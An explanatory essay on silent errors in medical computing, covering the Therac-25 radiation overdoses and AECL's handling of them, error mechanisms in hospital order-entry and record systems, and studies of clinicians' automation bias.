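AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction. They suspected that one of the three switches signalling the turntable's position had briefly failed. To test this, they wired the suspected fault into the machine and found weaknesses. One wrong signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous to the computer, and the pin that locked the turntable could slide out when the turntable was far from a proper position.

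This proved that a failed switch could cause trouble, but not that a switch had failed. AECL conceded in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause", and its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive. Leveson and Turner explain that hardware was easy to blame because the machine kept no record of what its program had been doing. After an accident, nobody could tell whether a switch had sent a wrong signal, the program had given a wrong command or a moving part had slipped, so a software error could always be mistaken for a brief hardware fault.

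AECL changed the switch circuit so that the computer could read the turntable's position even if one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving properly. In September 1985, it told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

Leveson and Turner can only guess where AECL's figure came from. A switch of this type typically fails about once in 100,000 uses. If an accident used to need one failure and now needed two independent ones, multiplying the probabilities would make it 100,000 times less likely. This calculation is valid for accidents that start with a broken switch, but a better switch doesn't prevent the others. If software caused even one overdose in ten, perfect switches could have made the machine at most ten times safer. For AECL's figure to hold for the whole machine, switches would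 have had to cause at least 99,999 of every 100,000 overdoses. AECL had investigated only one overdose and was not sure that a switch had caused it.

Leveson wrote in 2017 that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. She contrasted this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence and has lost no submarine since it began in 1963. The programme differs from medical device makers in many other ways, so its record cannot show that rejecting predicted probabilities prevented losses.

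Several people outside AECL wanted more than a better switch. Gordon Symonds, of the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau, analysed the whole machine after the accident and listed four changes it needed to comply with Canadian law. One was to make a dose-rate malfunction end the treatment, so that the operator could no longer continue by pressing "P". The Bureau asked AECL for the changes in November 1985. AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. An independent consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. The Bureau and the clinic's lawyer, who mentioned four incidents with the turntable at Hamilton, both asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not.

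American users got less information. AECL wrote to four of them on 1 August, asking them to check by eye that the equipment was in position before each treatment. The letter did not mention that a patient had been hurt. The FDA classified the resulting recall as Class II, the category for problems unlikely to cause serious harm.

### Yakima, December 1985

Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital received the modified switches on 5 and 6 September 1985. That December, a woman treated there developed red, parallel stripes on her right hip. The staff did not recognise the reaction as abnormal until January or February, and they went on treating her with the Therac-25 until 6 January.

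The hospital staff looked hard for a cause. Chemotherapy could not explain the stripes, and should have affected the other treated areas too. The staff X-rayed the heating pad the patient slept with, but its wires did not match the pattern. The slots in the trays that held blocks in the radiation beam could have produced stripes, but the hospital had already thrown the trays away and could not reconstruct how they had been arranged.

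On 31 January 1986 the hospital wrote to AECL. In a reply dated 24 February, AECL gave two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the injury, and added that there were "apparently" no other cases of similar damage. Leveson's appendix *Medical Devices* reports that AECL's evidence included its claimed five-orders-of-magnitude improvement in safety, and that the company did not investigate.

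The hospital had already accepted the same figure. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because AECL had installed additional safety devices. He quoted the claim of a five-orders-of-magnitude improvement with an exclamation mark, and calculated that this was 10,000,000 per cent. The staff recorded the injury as "cause unknown". Leveson and Turner think that the hospital had no reason to pursue the matter, given what it had been told, which seems fair.

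AECL's statement about other patients is harder to excuse, because the company knew about Hamilton. It may have regarded that accident as a different problem that it had already solved, and the word "apparently" made the statement less definite. But the statement left Yakima without the one fact that would have made a machine fault plausible. The reasoning was also circular, because AECL used the absence of other cases to reject a report and did not count rejected reports as cases.

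The cause of the stripes became clear only in February 1987, after a second overdose at the same hospital left a man with a similar striped burn. The staff then re-examined the woman and found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under the skin. Surgeons repaired the damage, and in 1993 she was alive with a minor disability. The hospital concluded that her dose had been much lower than the man's.

### Tyler, and a fault that anyone could reproduce

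When the first Tyler patient was burned in March 1986, AECL responded the same way. Its engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the physicist, said he asked about other accidents and AECL's staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. This was eight months after the Hamilton accident and about a month after the company's letter to Yakima.

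The engineers suggested an electric shock instead, which matched what the patient had felt. An independent engineering firm examined the machine and found that it did not appear capable of giving one. This ruled out the only alternative to an overdose, but the manufacturer had told the hospital that an overdose was impossible, and the hospital put the machine back into use.

Before Hager reproduced the second Tyler accident, AECL could counter a patient's sensations and a burn of uncertain origin with pages of technical reasons. After he reproduced it, anyone who typed fast enough could produce the malfunction and measure the dose.

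AECL reported the accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986, though the agency had already heard of them from the Texas health department. The same day, the company sent all users a letter telling them, as a temporary remedy, to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix the switch beneath it in the open position with electrical tape. On 2 May the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and rejected the letter, which described neither the defect nor its hazards and gave no reason for disabling the key. The FDA also objected that the letter's tone made the inconvenience to operators seem more important than the need for the change.

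### Five revisions of a repair plan

The FDA's finding obliged AECL to submit a plan for correcting the machine. The two sides exchanged drafts for more than a year.

| Date | What AECL proposed or supplied | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | First plan, with six items, including a correction of the Tyler fault and a faster beam shutdown | The FDA agreed with the direction, but asked for details and a test plan |
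| September 1986 | Documents on the software, but no test plan | FDA staff questioned whether AECL had adequate quality control for software |
| November and December 1986 | Revisions 1 and 2, with 12 more software changes, a test plan and clearer error messages | The FDA insisted that dose malfunctions suspend treatment, and AECL agreed |
| February and March 1987 | After the second Yakima overdose, a turntable sensor and interlock, then revision 3 | The FDA and Canada had AECL advise users to stop routine treatment |
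| May 1987 | Revision 4 | The FDA approved it on conditions, and raised the recall to Class I, the most serious |
| July 1987 | Revision 5, the final plan | The FDA had already approved it verbally |

AECL explained the missing test plan by saying that it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". In September 1986 it also assured the FDA that its proposed changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The Yakima overdose happened in January 1987, before AECL had installed the changes. An AECL manager said that the changes would have prevented the overdose, but this is hard to judge because the proposed shutdown circuit took its signal from the ion chambers, and the turntable position involved at Yakima had none.

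On 10 February 1987 the FDA found the Therac-25 defective for a second time. In an internal memorandum that month, the agency admitted that it could not find every way the software might fail, and that the machine's history gave no confidence that other dangerous errors were absent. It already knew of two more. One was a silent error in the strict sense, because the program replaced any dose entered below a certain level with a value from a stored table and did not tell the operator. The FDA therefore no longer asked only for corrections to known errors, but also required hardware that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place.

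Two of the additions were especially important: the single-pulse shutdown and the turntable position sensor. The shutdown worked without the software and stopped the beam after one high reading, where the old circuit had waited for three. The sensor was a potentiometer, a device whose electrical resistance changes as it turns, and it showed the operator exactly where the turntable was without relying on the three switches. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended a potentiometer 17 months earlier.

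Leveson and Turner conclude that users drove the repairs and that the manufacturer, AECL, was slow to respond. The users formed a group in 1986, and at its first meeting they complained that AECL gave them too little information. Its representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some clinics had already added their own protection. Vancouver had installed an interlock that AECL called redundant, but the users disagreed. In March 1987 the users, AECL, and US and Canadian regulators reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a course of action in one day.

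That meeting also showed how little anyone outside AECL could check. Users asked for an independent evaluation of the software, a printed log of the machine's actions and access to the program. The company's quality assurance manager said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them. He refused access to the program and said the computer had too little memory for a log. In June an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results, meant to prove that the Tyler fault was gone, indicated that it was still there. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

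### Operators, software, design or interface

Observers have blamed the accidents on operator error, a software bug, unsafe design and an interface designed mainly for convenience. The evidence for operator error is weak. The operators at Hamilton and Tyler followed their training and the prompts on their screens, and AECL ruled out operator error in its letter to Yakima. Pressing "P" did give some patients several overdoses instead of one, but no operator could have known this. Leveson and Turner add that almost anything that goes wrong, including a designer's oversight, is human error in some sense, so the label explains very little.

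The entry for the Therac-25 in the recall data published by GAO gives two software defects as the cause. The entry is thin. It dates the recall to June 1987, covers only the five American machines and lists no problem report, although AECL had filed one on the Tyler accidents. Without the two defects, the Tyler overdoses and the second Yakima overdose would not have happened. But the Therac-20 contained the Tyler error and hurt nobody, so that error was not enough by itself. Correcting it would also have left the Yakima error in place, which fits Leveson and Turner's warning that "there is always another software bug."

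"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" favours an explanation based on the whole system. It lists AECL's failure to follow up reports, its trust in software that had replaced hardware interlocks, its poor programming practice and its unrealistic risk assessments. An investigator could draw up a list this broad after almost any accident, which makes it hard to test as a whole, but parts of it can be tested. The Therac-20 and a later safety analysis by AECL both support the point about interlocks. For that analysis, an outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no path that would make it fail, but could not be confident in it because it was so complex. AECL decided to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

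In November 1985, Canada requested changes including an independent check on the turntable and an end to treatment after a dose malfunction. The turntable check would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, when the turntable was where the prescription required but the beam was wrong. Ending treatment after a dose malfunction would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second exposure, but not his first. No single safeguard would have prevented all the harm, which favours an explanation with several causes. The failure to follow up reports matters most for the later victims, because a serious investigation of Still's question in June 1985 might have found the danger before any of them was hurt.

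The sharpest disagreement is about the interface. Leveson and Turner call it "really a side issue", while Edward Miller of the FDA drew his first lesson from it, that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe. But Leveson and Turner agree that AECL gained convenience at the expense of safety when it let operators correct one entry without retyping the rest, and accept old values by pressing return. Leveson treats the conflict as a separate lesson in both her appendix and her 2017 article.

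The accidents give each side some support. At Tyler, quick editing triggered the fault, and AECL tried to remove that trigger with electrical tape. A clumsier interface would probably have kept the fault hidden for longer, but it would not have prevented the second Yakima overdose, which involved no editing. The "P" key had a wider effect, because it made another exposure easy at Hamilton, at Tyler and in the second Yakima accident. It is therefore fair to call the interface a "side issue" in explaining why the machine could produce an overdose at all, but the phrase understates how much the interface added to the doses that patients received.

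### The missing inquiry

These judgements rest on an incomplete record because there was no official inquiry. The evidence from the first three accidents is especially poor, since Kennestone had no printout and Yakima had discarded its trays. Leveson and Turner had to infer most of what they say about AECL's management and quality control from letters and testimony. Much of that material came from lawsuits, in which both sides had reasons to be selective. Many of the documents are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check how Leveson and Turner used them.

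One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years and left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one lawsuit tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. None of the AECL employees who testified in that case could say what training or experience the programmer had.

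## How hospital information systems produce errors that nobody sees

Leveson and Turner had to work from lawsuits and letters, but researchers who study hospital record systems can watch people use them. Ash, Berg and Coiera did so for their 2004 paper, and also interviewed clinicians. The paper classifies silent errors by what the system was supposed to help people do. Some errors arise when staff enter or look up information, others when they communicate and coordinate their work. Each group contains two kinds of mismatch between the system and the job:

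| What staff are doing | Where the system fits badly | Typical results |
|---|---|---|
| Entering and retrieving information | The screen needs steadier attention than people can give it amid constant interruptions | Choosing the wrong patient or the wrong item |
| Entering and retrieving information | The system puts too much weight on structured and complete data | Loss of concentration, information scattered over many screens, notes too full to read |
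| Communicating and coordinating | The software treats shared, improvised work as a fixed series of steps | Trouble with urgent orders and patient transfers, workarounds |
| Communicating and coordinating | The software treats communication as the delivery of data | Orders that nobody sees, less feedback, too many alerts, fewer informal checks |

Observation suits this subject because a researcher can follow an order from the doctor's screen to the nurse's and notice a mismatch that neither of them can see. Interviews add what people meant to do, which no computer log records. Together, these methods can show that an error occurs and how, but not how often it occurs or whether the same staff would have made fewer mistakes on paper. Researchers looking for the bad effects of computers are also likely to overlook the errors that computers prevent. It is safest to read the classification as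 a list of mechanisms, and some real errors fit more than one.

### Choosing the wrong line

The most detailed description of these mechanisms comes from *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005), a study of one 750-bed American teaching hospital that had used the same commercial ordering system since 1997. The system listed patients alphabetically in small type instead of grouping them by room or care team. Some screens did not show the patient's name.

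Suppose a junior doctor at such a hospital wants to order a sedative for Mr Harris. A nurse interrupts with a question, and when the doctor turns back to the patient list, she clicks on Mr Harrison, one line down. The next screen shows drugs but not the patient's name. The dose she enters is sensible, so the pharmacist approves it. The ward nurse finds a new drug on Mr Harrison's medication list and gives it to him.

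Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2007), in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences*, use the term *juxtaposition error* for a clinician's clicking on the name or drug next to the right one. With paper records, the doctor would have written the order in the patient's own chart, and could have noticed the mistake when she picked the chart up. One hospital employee they surveyed listed the cues that the computer had removed: "location, color, thickness of chart".

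A later check may make a wrong order harder to notice. In many hospitals, nurses scan the barcode on a packaged dose before they give it, and the computer compares the drug with the order. The scan is an independent check on the nurse's choice of package, but not on the doctor's order. According to a commentary published by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, if the order is wrong, the scan will confirm it as correct. It may even reassure a nurse who was wondering about an unusual drug.

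Choosing the wrong item from a menu can do as much harm as choosing the wrong patient. In a case that AHRQ published, a doctor in training had to order a CT scan of a patient's abdomen. She wanted the patient to drink contrast, a substance that makes organs easier to see, but not to have it injected. She had taken the online course on the ordering system five weeks earlier and only vaguely remembered the steps. The menu was long and inconsistently labeled. She chose "CT Abdomen and Pelvis with contrast," assumed that this covered only the scan, and placed a separate order for the oral contrast.

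The item she had chosen included both oral and injected contrast, and the patient received both. Nobody after her made a mistake, because the radiology staff followed the order. The team discovered the error the next day, when they saw both kinds of contrast on the images. Over the next few days the patient's creatinine rose, a sign of worsening kidney function. Injected contrast can cause this, although a sick patient's kidneys may worsen for other reasons.

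A paper request might have prevented this error, but only if the doctor had written "oral contrast only". If she had written "with contrast", the request would have been ambiguous, and the radiology staff would have had a reason to telephone her. The menu turned the same ambiguity into a definite instruction, so they had no reason to ask.

### Scattered information and ready-made doses

A clinician can lose track of a patient's case even without clicking on the wrong line. Ash told Diagnostic Imaging that overly structured forms can break a doctor's concentration, because writing out a case is part of working out the diagnosis. Switching between screens can have a similar effect, since the doctor no longer sees the whole case at once.

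At the teaching hospital, a doctor might need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. To change a prescription, the doctor had to enter the new order and separately cancel the old one. If a doctor ordered a drug every six hours and overlooked an existing order for the same drug every eight hours, both stayed active. Each order looked correct by itself, but a nurse who followed both would give seven doses a day instead of four. On a one-page paper drug chart, the old order would have been a few lines above the new one, where the doctor could see it while writing. Paper would lose much of this advantage for a patient whose drugs filled several pages.

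The same system misled doctors about doses without displaying anything false. Its screens listed each drug in the sizes that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought only 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg. Some junior doctors took this for the usual or the lowest effective dose and ordered it. The pharmacist and nurse saw a valid order for a stocked product, and the patient received too little of the drug. A blank paper form suggests no dose, so a doctor who did not know the right one would have realised this on starting to write and had to look it up or ask.

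Systems can also retrieve the wrong result without anyone noticing. *Electronic health records*, a review of the risks of such systems, mentions a patient whose cancer treatment started several years late because the system directed the doctor to an old, normal examination instead of the latest one. In a paper file with the newest result on top, the doctor would probably have seen the abnormal result first, provided somebody had filed it.

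### Copied notes

A record can also mislead because it contains too much. Most record systems let clinicians paste text from an earlier note or carry a whole note forward and edit it. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which at least 90 per cent of inpatient notes came from copying or templates. It also cites other studies that linked copying to diagnostic errors that could have caused moderate to severe harm.

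Suppose a doctor copies Monday's note into a new note on Tuesday. Monday's plan was to continue a drug, but the team decided that evening to stop it. She updates the test results but forgets to change the plan. The note now has Tuesday's date and her signature, so a colleague on the night shift reads the plan as a new decision and prescribes the drug again. On paper, she would have had to write the old plan out by hand to make the same mistake, and she might have noticed that it was out of date.

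Copying also makes one statement look like several. If five notes in a row give the same diagnosis, a reader may think five clinicians agreed on it, when four of them pasted what the first had written.

Corby and her team interviewed 22 doctors, other clinicians and medical students at one academic centre in 2023. All 22 said that copying could add errors to notes, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text. Some also described colleagues who copied from other people's notes without naming the source or checking the facts. The interviewees kept copying because they had too much to write. One senior doctor called copying "a survival mechanism", and another copied more on busy days. If many clinicians do the same, outdated text enters the record mostly when they have the least time to read it through.

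The interviews do not measure how many notes are wrong. The participants had volunteered after an earlier survey on copying, so they may have held stronger views than their colleagues. They gave good reasons to keep the tools. For example, pasting a radiologist's report preserves its exact wording, whereas a doctor who retypes or dictates it may change the meaning. The participants wanted better training and expected artificial intelligence to improve the tools. Corby and colleagues doubt that a single rule on copying could work for a whole health system, because its value differs so much between specialties. Emergency doctors mostly see new patients and have little to copy, while doctors who follow a chronic illness for years rely on copying.

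### Work that does not follow the program's steps

The errors of communication and coordination begin with a wrong idea of how hospitals work. Order entry software is designed as if a doctor makes a decision and then sends it to the people who carry it out. *Order creation and communication in healthcare* (2003), a study based on fieldwork, instead describes orders emerging from exchanges among doctors, nurses, patients and relatives. Software built for the simpler process can lose an order whenever events happen in a different sequence.

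Surgery caused this problem at the teaching hospital. When a patient had an operation, the system cancelled all earlier drug orders and held the surgeon's new orders until a nurse in the recovery room activated them. Even then, the system did not release the drugs until a doctor went back in and reactivated each earlier prescription. Surgical trainees told Koppel and colleagues that they sometimes overlooked this step. The surgeon had entered the orders and the nurse had activated them, so each could believe the job was done while the patient went without the drugs. With paper orders, the nurse who received the patient on the ward could have acted on the surgeon's sheet as soon as she read it.

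The system could also suspend new prescriptions for a patient who had already left the recovery room. If nobody had logged the patient out, the computer still listed the patient there, even when the doctor was standing at the patient's bedside on the ward. Entering an order after midnight could also delay care. A doctor who admitted a patient late in the evening might ask for a blood test "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. If the trainee entered the order for "tomorrow" after midnight, the system scheduled the test 24 hours late.

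Some of the worst gaps in treatment opened where the hospital used paper and computer together. Specialists had to approve certain antibiotics, and an approval usually lasted three days. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. But doctors now wrote their orders on the computer, so many never saw the sticker. The approval ran out and the patient stopped receiving the drug. Anyone who looked at the record later could not tell whether a doctor had stopped the antibiotic on purpose, so some of these gaps went on indefinitely. Doctors working only on paper would have seen the sticker when they opened the chart to write the next order, and a fully computerized system could have shown the reminder on the ordering screen.

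Staff respond to awkward systems with *workarounds*, unofficial ways to get the job done, and these can put false information into the record. Nurses at the hospital were supposed to record each drug as they gave it, but this meant stopping their round, finding a free terminal, logging on, finding the patient and entering the time for every drug separately. Nurses reported that they did not record up to 60 per cent of drugs when they gave them. They entered these at the end of the shift, or a nurse manager filled them in with a single command.

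A record completed in this way looks like an accurate one. An hour's difference matters little for most drugs, but some antibiotics can be toxic, and doctors need to know exactly when a patient had the last dose. Many doctors at the hospital knew the times were unreliable and went to ask the nurse. A new doctor who did not know this would have had no reason to doubt the screen. Paper might not have revealed the problem either, since nurses can also fill in a paper chart at the end of a shift.

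### Orders that nobody receives

Before computers, a doctor who wanted something done quickly often told a nurse, and the nurse's reply showed that she had understood. Ash and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication" in computerised hospitals, where people assume that the right person will see and act on whatever they enter. One hospital employee in their survey said that staff "began to assume the system had it" and stopped telling each other. In about half of the comments on communication, respondents instead credited the computer with reducing the need to clarify orders. Both can be true, because a typed order is easier to understand than a scribbled one but doesn't show the sender whether anybody has read it.

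For six days, nobody at the teaching hospital acted on a doctor's order for a drug to prevent a patient's body from rejecting a transplanted organ. The doctor had entered the order in a separate part of the screen for drugs that the pharmacy did not normally stock. The system did not send the order to the pharmacy or show it in the main list of the patient's drugs, so the list looked complete to the nurses. With a paper order, a nurse would probably have asked the pharmacy for the drug on the first day and learned that it was not in stock.

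The VA's "unknown queue", described earlier, was the same failure on a much larger scale. The doctor saw a finished order, but the clinic that should have received it saw nothing, as it would if no patient had needed an appointment, so neither could discover the error alone. The patient was the person most likely to notice, but only if she knew to expect a call.

Paper referrals get lost too, and the recipient has no record of a slip that never arrived. But a mail room that could not match the address on a form would probably have sent it back. The VA's new software also detected the problem and set these orders aside, but its designers had not programmed it to notify the sender.

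Hospitals have long relied on people to catch each other's mistakes, and a computer can weaken this protection by changing what each person expects of the others. At the teaching hospital, allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed an order, which junior doctors said encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Warnings about dangerous drug combinations appeared only on the pharmacy's own computer, so a pharmacist had to telephone the doctor about each one. The pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4 per cent, but they could not know when a sensible prescription was for the wrong patient.

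### How common the problems are

Other researchers tried to put numbers on these problems. Between 2002 and 2004, Koppel and colleagues combined 32 individual interviews and five focus groups with observation of doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They identified 22 ways in which the ordering system made prescribing errors more likely. Ten came from scattered information and poor links between the hospital's computers, and twelve from a poor fit between the software and the way people worked. They then surveyed 261 junior doctors, nearly nine-tenths of those who regularly used the system. These are some of the answers, covering the previous three months:

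| What the doctors reported | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to judge the range of doses for an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment because of late reapproval | 83% | 40% |
| Felt uncertain about a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient they were ordering for | 55% | 23% |
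| Cancelled a drug several hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% |

The article's summary overstates these results, though they are still worrying. It says that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each of the risks, and that this indicates the risks occurred weekly or more often. In the article's table of eight risks, the share of doctors who had ever met a given risk ranges from 51 to 92 per cent and averages about three-quarters. The highest weekly figure was about 55 per cent, for difficulty in specifying drugs or ordering ones outside the hospital's standard list.

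The survey also measured risks instead of errors, as its authors acknowledge. This matters especially for the question about identifying patients. A doctor who cannot tell whose record is open can check, but the silent error happens to a doctor who feels certain and is wrong, and who would answer "never". The 55 per cent figure may therefore include many harmless moments of doubt and miss some dangerous mistakes.

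The study also covered only one hospital and one system, though by some estimates that system had held as much as 60 per cent of the market. It did not compare the system with paper, and Koppel and his co-authors point out that many of the same errors had existed before computers. They also thought many of the problems would be easy to correct. Not all 22 risks were silent. Everyone noticed when the system crashed, which it did two or three times a week for at least 15 minutes.

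Ash's team, meanwhile, went back into hospitals with a wider question. Between August 2004 and April 2005, they spent 390 hours observing 142 people at five American hospitals and formally interviewed 32. Emily Campbell and others on the team published the results in 2006, in *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, which sorts what they saw into nine types. New kinds of errors are only one of the nine. The team then turned the types into questions for a national telephone survey, whose results Ash and colleagues reported in 2007:

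| Type of unintended consequence | What the team saw | Hospitals that rated it moderately to very important |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The system's steps did not match how people worked | 88% |
| Communication | Staff assumed that the right person would see an entry | 84% |
| Overdependence on technology | Work broke down when the computer did | 83% |
| System demands | The system needed constant maintenance, training and new equipment | 82% |
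| Emotions | Users had strong feelings, many of them negative | 80% |
| More or new work | Doctors spent extra time on required entries and alerts | 72% |
| New kinds of errors | Clinicians clicked on the adjacent patient or drug, for example | 47% |
| Changes in power | Doctors lost authority to nurses, computer staff and managers | 36% |
| Persistence of paper | Staff went on using paper beside the computer | Not asked |

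The team tried to reach all 561 American hospitals recorded as having computerised order entry. They reached 265, of which 89 did not have it, and completed 176 interviews. They calculated a response rate of 47 per cent. They left out the persistence of paper because they no longer considered it a bad thing, now that staff used paper mainly as a temporary aid to memory. The antibiotic stickers at the teaching hospital are a strong counterexample to that view.

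The survey may understate how much errors mattered to hospitals. Fewer than half rated errors as important, but the person interviewed by telephone was usually a member of the computer staff with a clinical background. Ash and her team suspected that such people believed in the system and assumed that somebody would catch its errors in time. The survey also asked about errors separately from workflow and communication, which more than four-fifths of the hospitals rated as important and which account for half of the silent errors in the 2004 classification. A hospital could therefore report serious trouble with communication without thinking of the orders that went astray as errors.

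These problems may not go away as staff get used to a new system. The hospitals surveyed had used their systems for between six months and 25 years, and their ratings of the problems did not vary with the length of use. If the problems faded with experience, hospitals with older systems should have rated them lower. This evidence is weak, because the survey compared different hospitals at one moment and did not follow any of them over time.

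The Australian study *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* examined prescriptions on wards at two hospitals before and after they introduced electronic prescribing. The researchers attributed 358 of the 1,029 prescribing errors found after the change, or about 35 per cent, to the new systems, slightly more than one for every two admissions. Only 11 were serious. The rate of system-related errors differed between wards in the same hospital, with 0.48 per admission on one and 0.75 on another.

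Such differences fit a finding in *The Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology Revisited* (2016), which Ash, Berg and Coiera wrote twelve years after their first paper on the subject. Studies of patient outcomes had found that identical systems produced different results in different organisations. This supports the original argument that silent errors come from how a system fits the work around it, because a fault in the software alone should have caused similar trouble in every hospital that used it. It also means that a hospital cannot assume a product is safe because it worked well elsewhere. By 2016, researchers had produced many detailed classifications of causes but still had little data on frequency.

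## Why clinicians accept wrong output

Many of the staff in these hospital studies could have checked what the screen showed by opening the paper chart, telephoning the pharmacy or looking up the drug, but often they did not. Ash's team had seen this in its fieldwork and listed overdependence on technology among the nine unintended consequences of computerised ordering. *Overdependence on Technology*, a separate 2007 paper by Emily Campbell, Ash and three colleagues, describes clinicians who could not work well when the system was down, and clinicians who assumed that whatever the computer showed or permitted must be right.

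When Ash and colleagues surveyed American hospitals, 83 per cent rated dependence on the computer as moderately to very important. This is the best-known figure on dependence, but it concerns only breakdowns, because the interviewers had asked whether it would be a significant issue if the computer went down. A hospital whose staff checked everything the computer displayed could still answer yes. The remarks respondents volunteered are more relevant to trust. One said that people expect computers to catch errors "and therefore don't examine things as closely". Others mentioned staff who no longer questioned order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common conditions) and junior doctors who did not know how to use the paper system. These remarks came mostly from computer staff describing their clinical colleagues, and nobody counted how often the behaviour occurred.

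Clinicians can trust a machine even when another source contradicts it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a column by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a nurse who noticed that an automated drug cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record. The nurse believed the display, which was wrong. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) discusses another nurse, who gave a very high dose of insulin before looking into it. The cabinet's error was not silent, because the handwritten entry contradicted it. But an independent source protects a patient only if the person reading it is willing to believe it over the machine.

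### How checking fails

Most research on automation bias has studied aviation and process control, and the main explanations come from there. The simplest is that people given a computer's advice look at less of the other information available. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people who checked less of the relevant information were more likely to follow wrong advice. On a ward, a doctor might see a mistaken alert about a drug and remove the drug without opening the reference page that would have shown the mistake.

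Looking at more information does not always help. In other experiments, some participants opened everything they needed to recognise that the advice was wrong, but followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Hospitals would have trouble detecting it from the computer's log, which would record that the doctor had opened the right page.

When a computer system sometimes shows alerts, a doctor may also take the absence of one as a sign that the computer has checked the prescription and found it safe. Paper forms don't create this problem because they never show alerts. The doctor's inference is sound only if the software checks for the kind of error in question, and users often don't know what it checks for. At the teaching hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, warnings about dangerous drug combinations appeared only on the pharmacy's computer, so their absence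 from the doctor's screen was no evidence of safety.

Lyell and colleagues say that researchers have not settled which of the proposed causes operate, or when. Many specialists had thought that automation bias arises only when people handle several tasks at once, as pilots do. Prescribing for one patient at a time is a useful test of that view, and nobody had tried it before 2017.

### An experiment with 120 medical students

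Lyell's team recruited 120 medical students in Australia who were in the final two years of their degrees and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, entering drugs from a list. Every list contained one drug that the patient should never have received, and the rest were safe. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

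In three of the cases, the student had no decision support. The researchers told the student this and advised checking for errors with the built-in drug reference, a standard Australian handbook. In three other cases, the support was correct, and an alert appeared only for the dangerous drug. In the remaining three, the support was wrong, and an alert appeared for a safe drug but not for the dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of support for each student's cases. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the handbook. Each alert had a link to the relevant page.

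| Decision support | Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Withheld a safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without correct alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs, even though the handbook would have identified them. With correct alerts, they missed one in twelve, each time by overriding the alert. They often explained that the patient usually took the drug or needed treatment for the condition.

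The comparison between no support and incorrect support is more relevant to silent errors, because in both situations the students had the same handbook and saw no warning about the dangerous drug. They missed 49.1 per cent of the dangerous drugs without support and 77.8 per cent with incorrect support, which suggests that they searched less carefully when they believed the computer was checking too. However, every case with incorrect support also contained a false alert, which may explain some of the increase. After removing the safe drug it flagged, a student may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it had no cases in which the software only failed to warn.

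The false alerts also misled students, who withheld the safe drug in nearly two-thirds of the cases although the handbook contradicted the alert. Those who overrode a false alert commonly said they had looked and found no such problem listed, so checking worked for the students who did it and believed what they read.

The researchers also varied the difficulty. Students had to prescribe three drugs in some cases and eight in others, and in some cases the program interrupted them with a dose calculation. Neither change affected automation bias. This is only weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because the longer cases turned out to be no harder. Without support, students missed about as many dangerous drugs in the long cases as in the short ones. Interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned, whereas a real ward offers less help like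 this.

The article reports that correct support cut all prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. These percentages compare raw totals, but the researchers had excluded cases in which the interruption failed to appear, and more of these were unsupported than wrongly supported. Per case, incorrect support raised errors by closer to 70 per cent.

### How often support can be wrong before it does harm

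Lyell and colleagues did not calculate how often the support would have to be wrong before students were better off without it, but their figures allow a rough answer. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the support is wrong. Students miss 77.8 per cent of the dangerous drugs in those cases and 8.3 per cent in the rest. The support breaks even when the combined rate equals the 49.1 per cent that students miss without it:

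8.3 × (1 − *p*) + 77.8 × *p* = 49.1

Counting only omission errors, the support could be wrong in about 59 per cent of cases (40.8 ÷ 69.5) before it did net harm.

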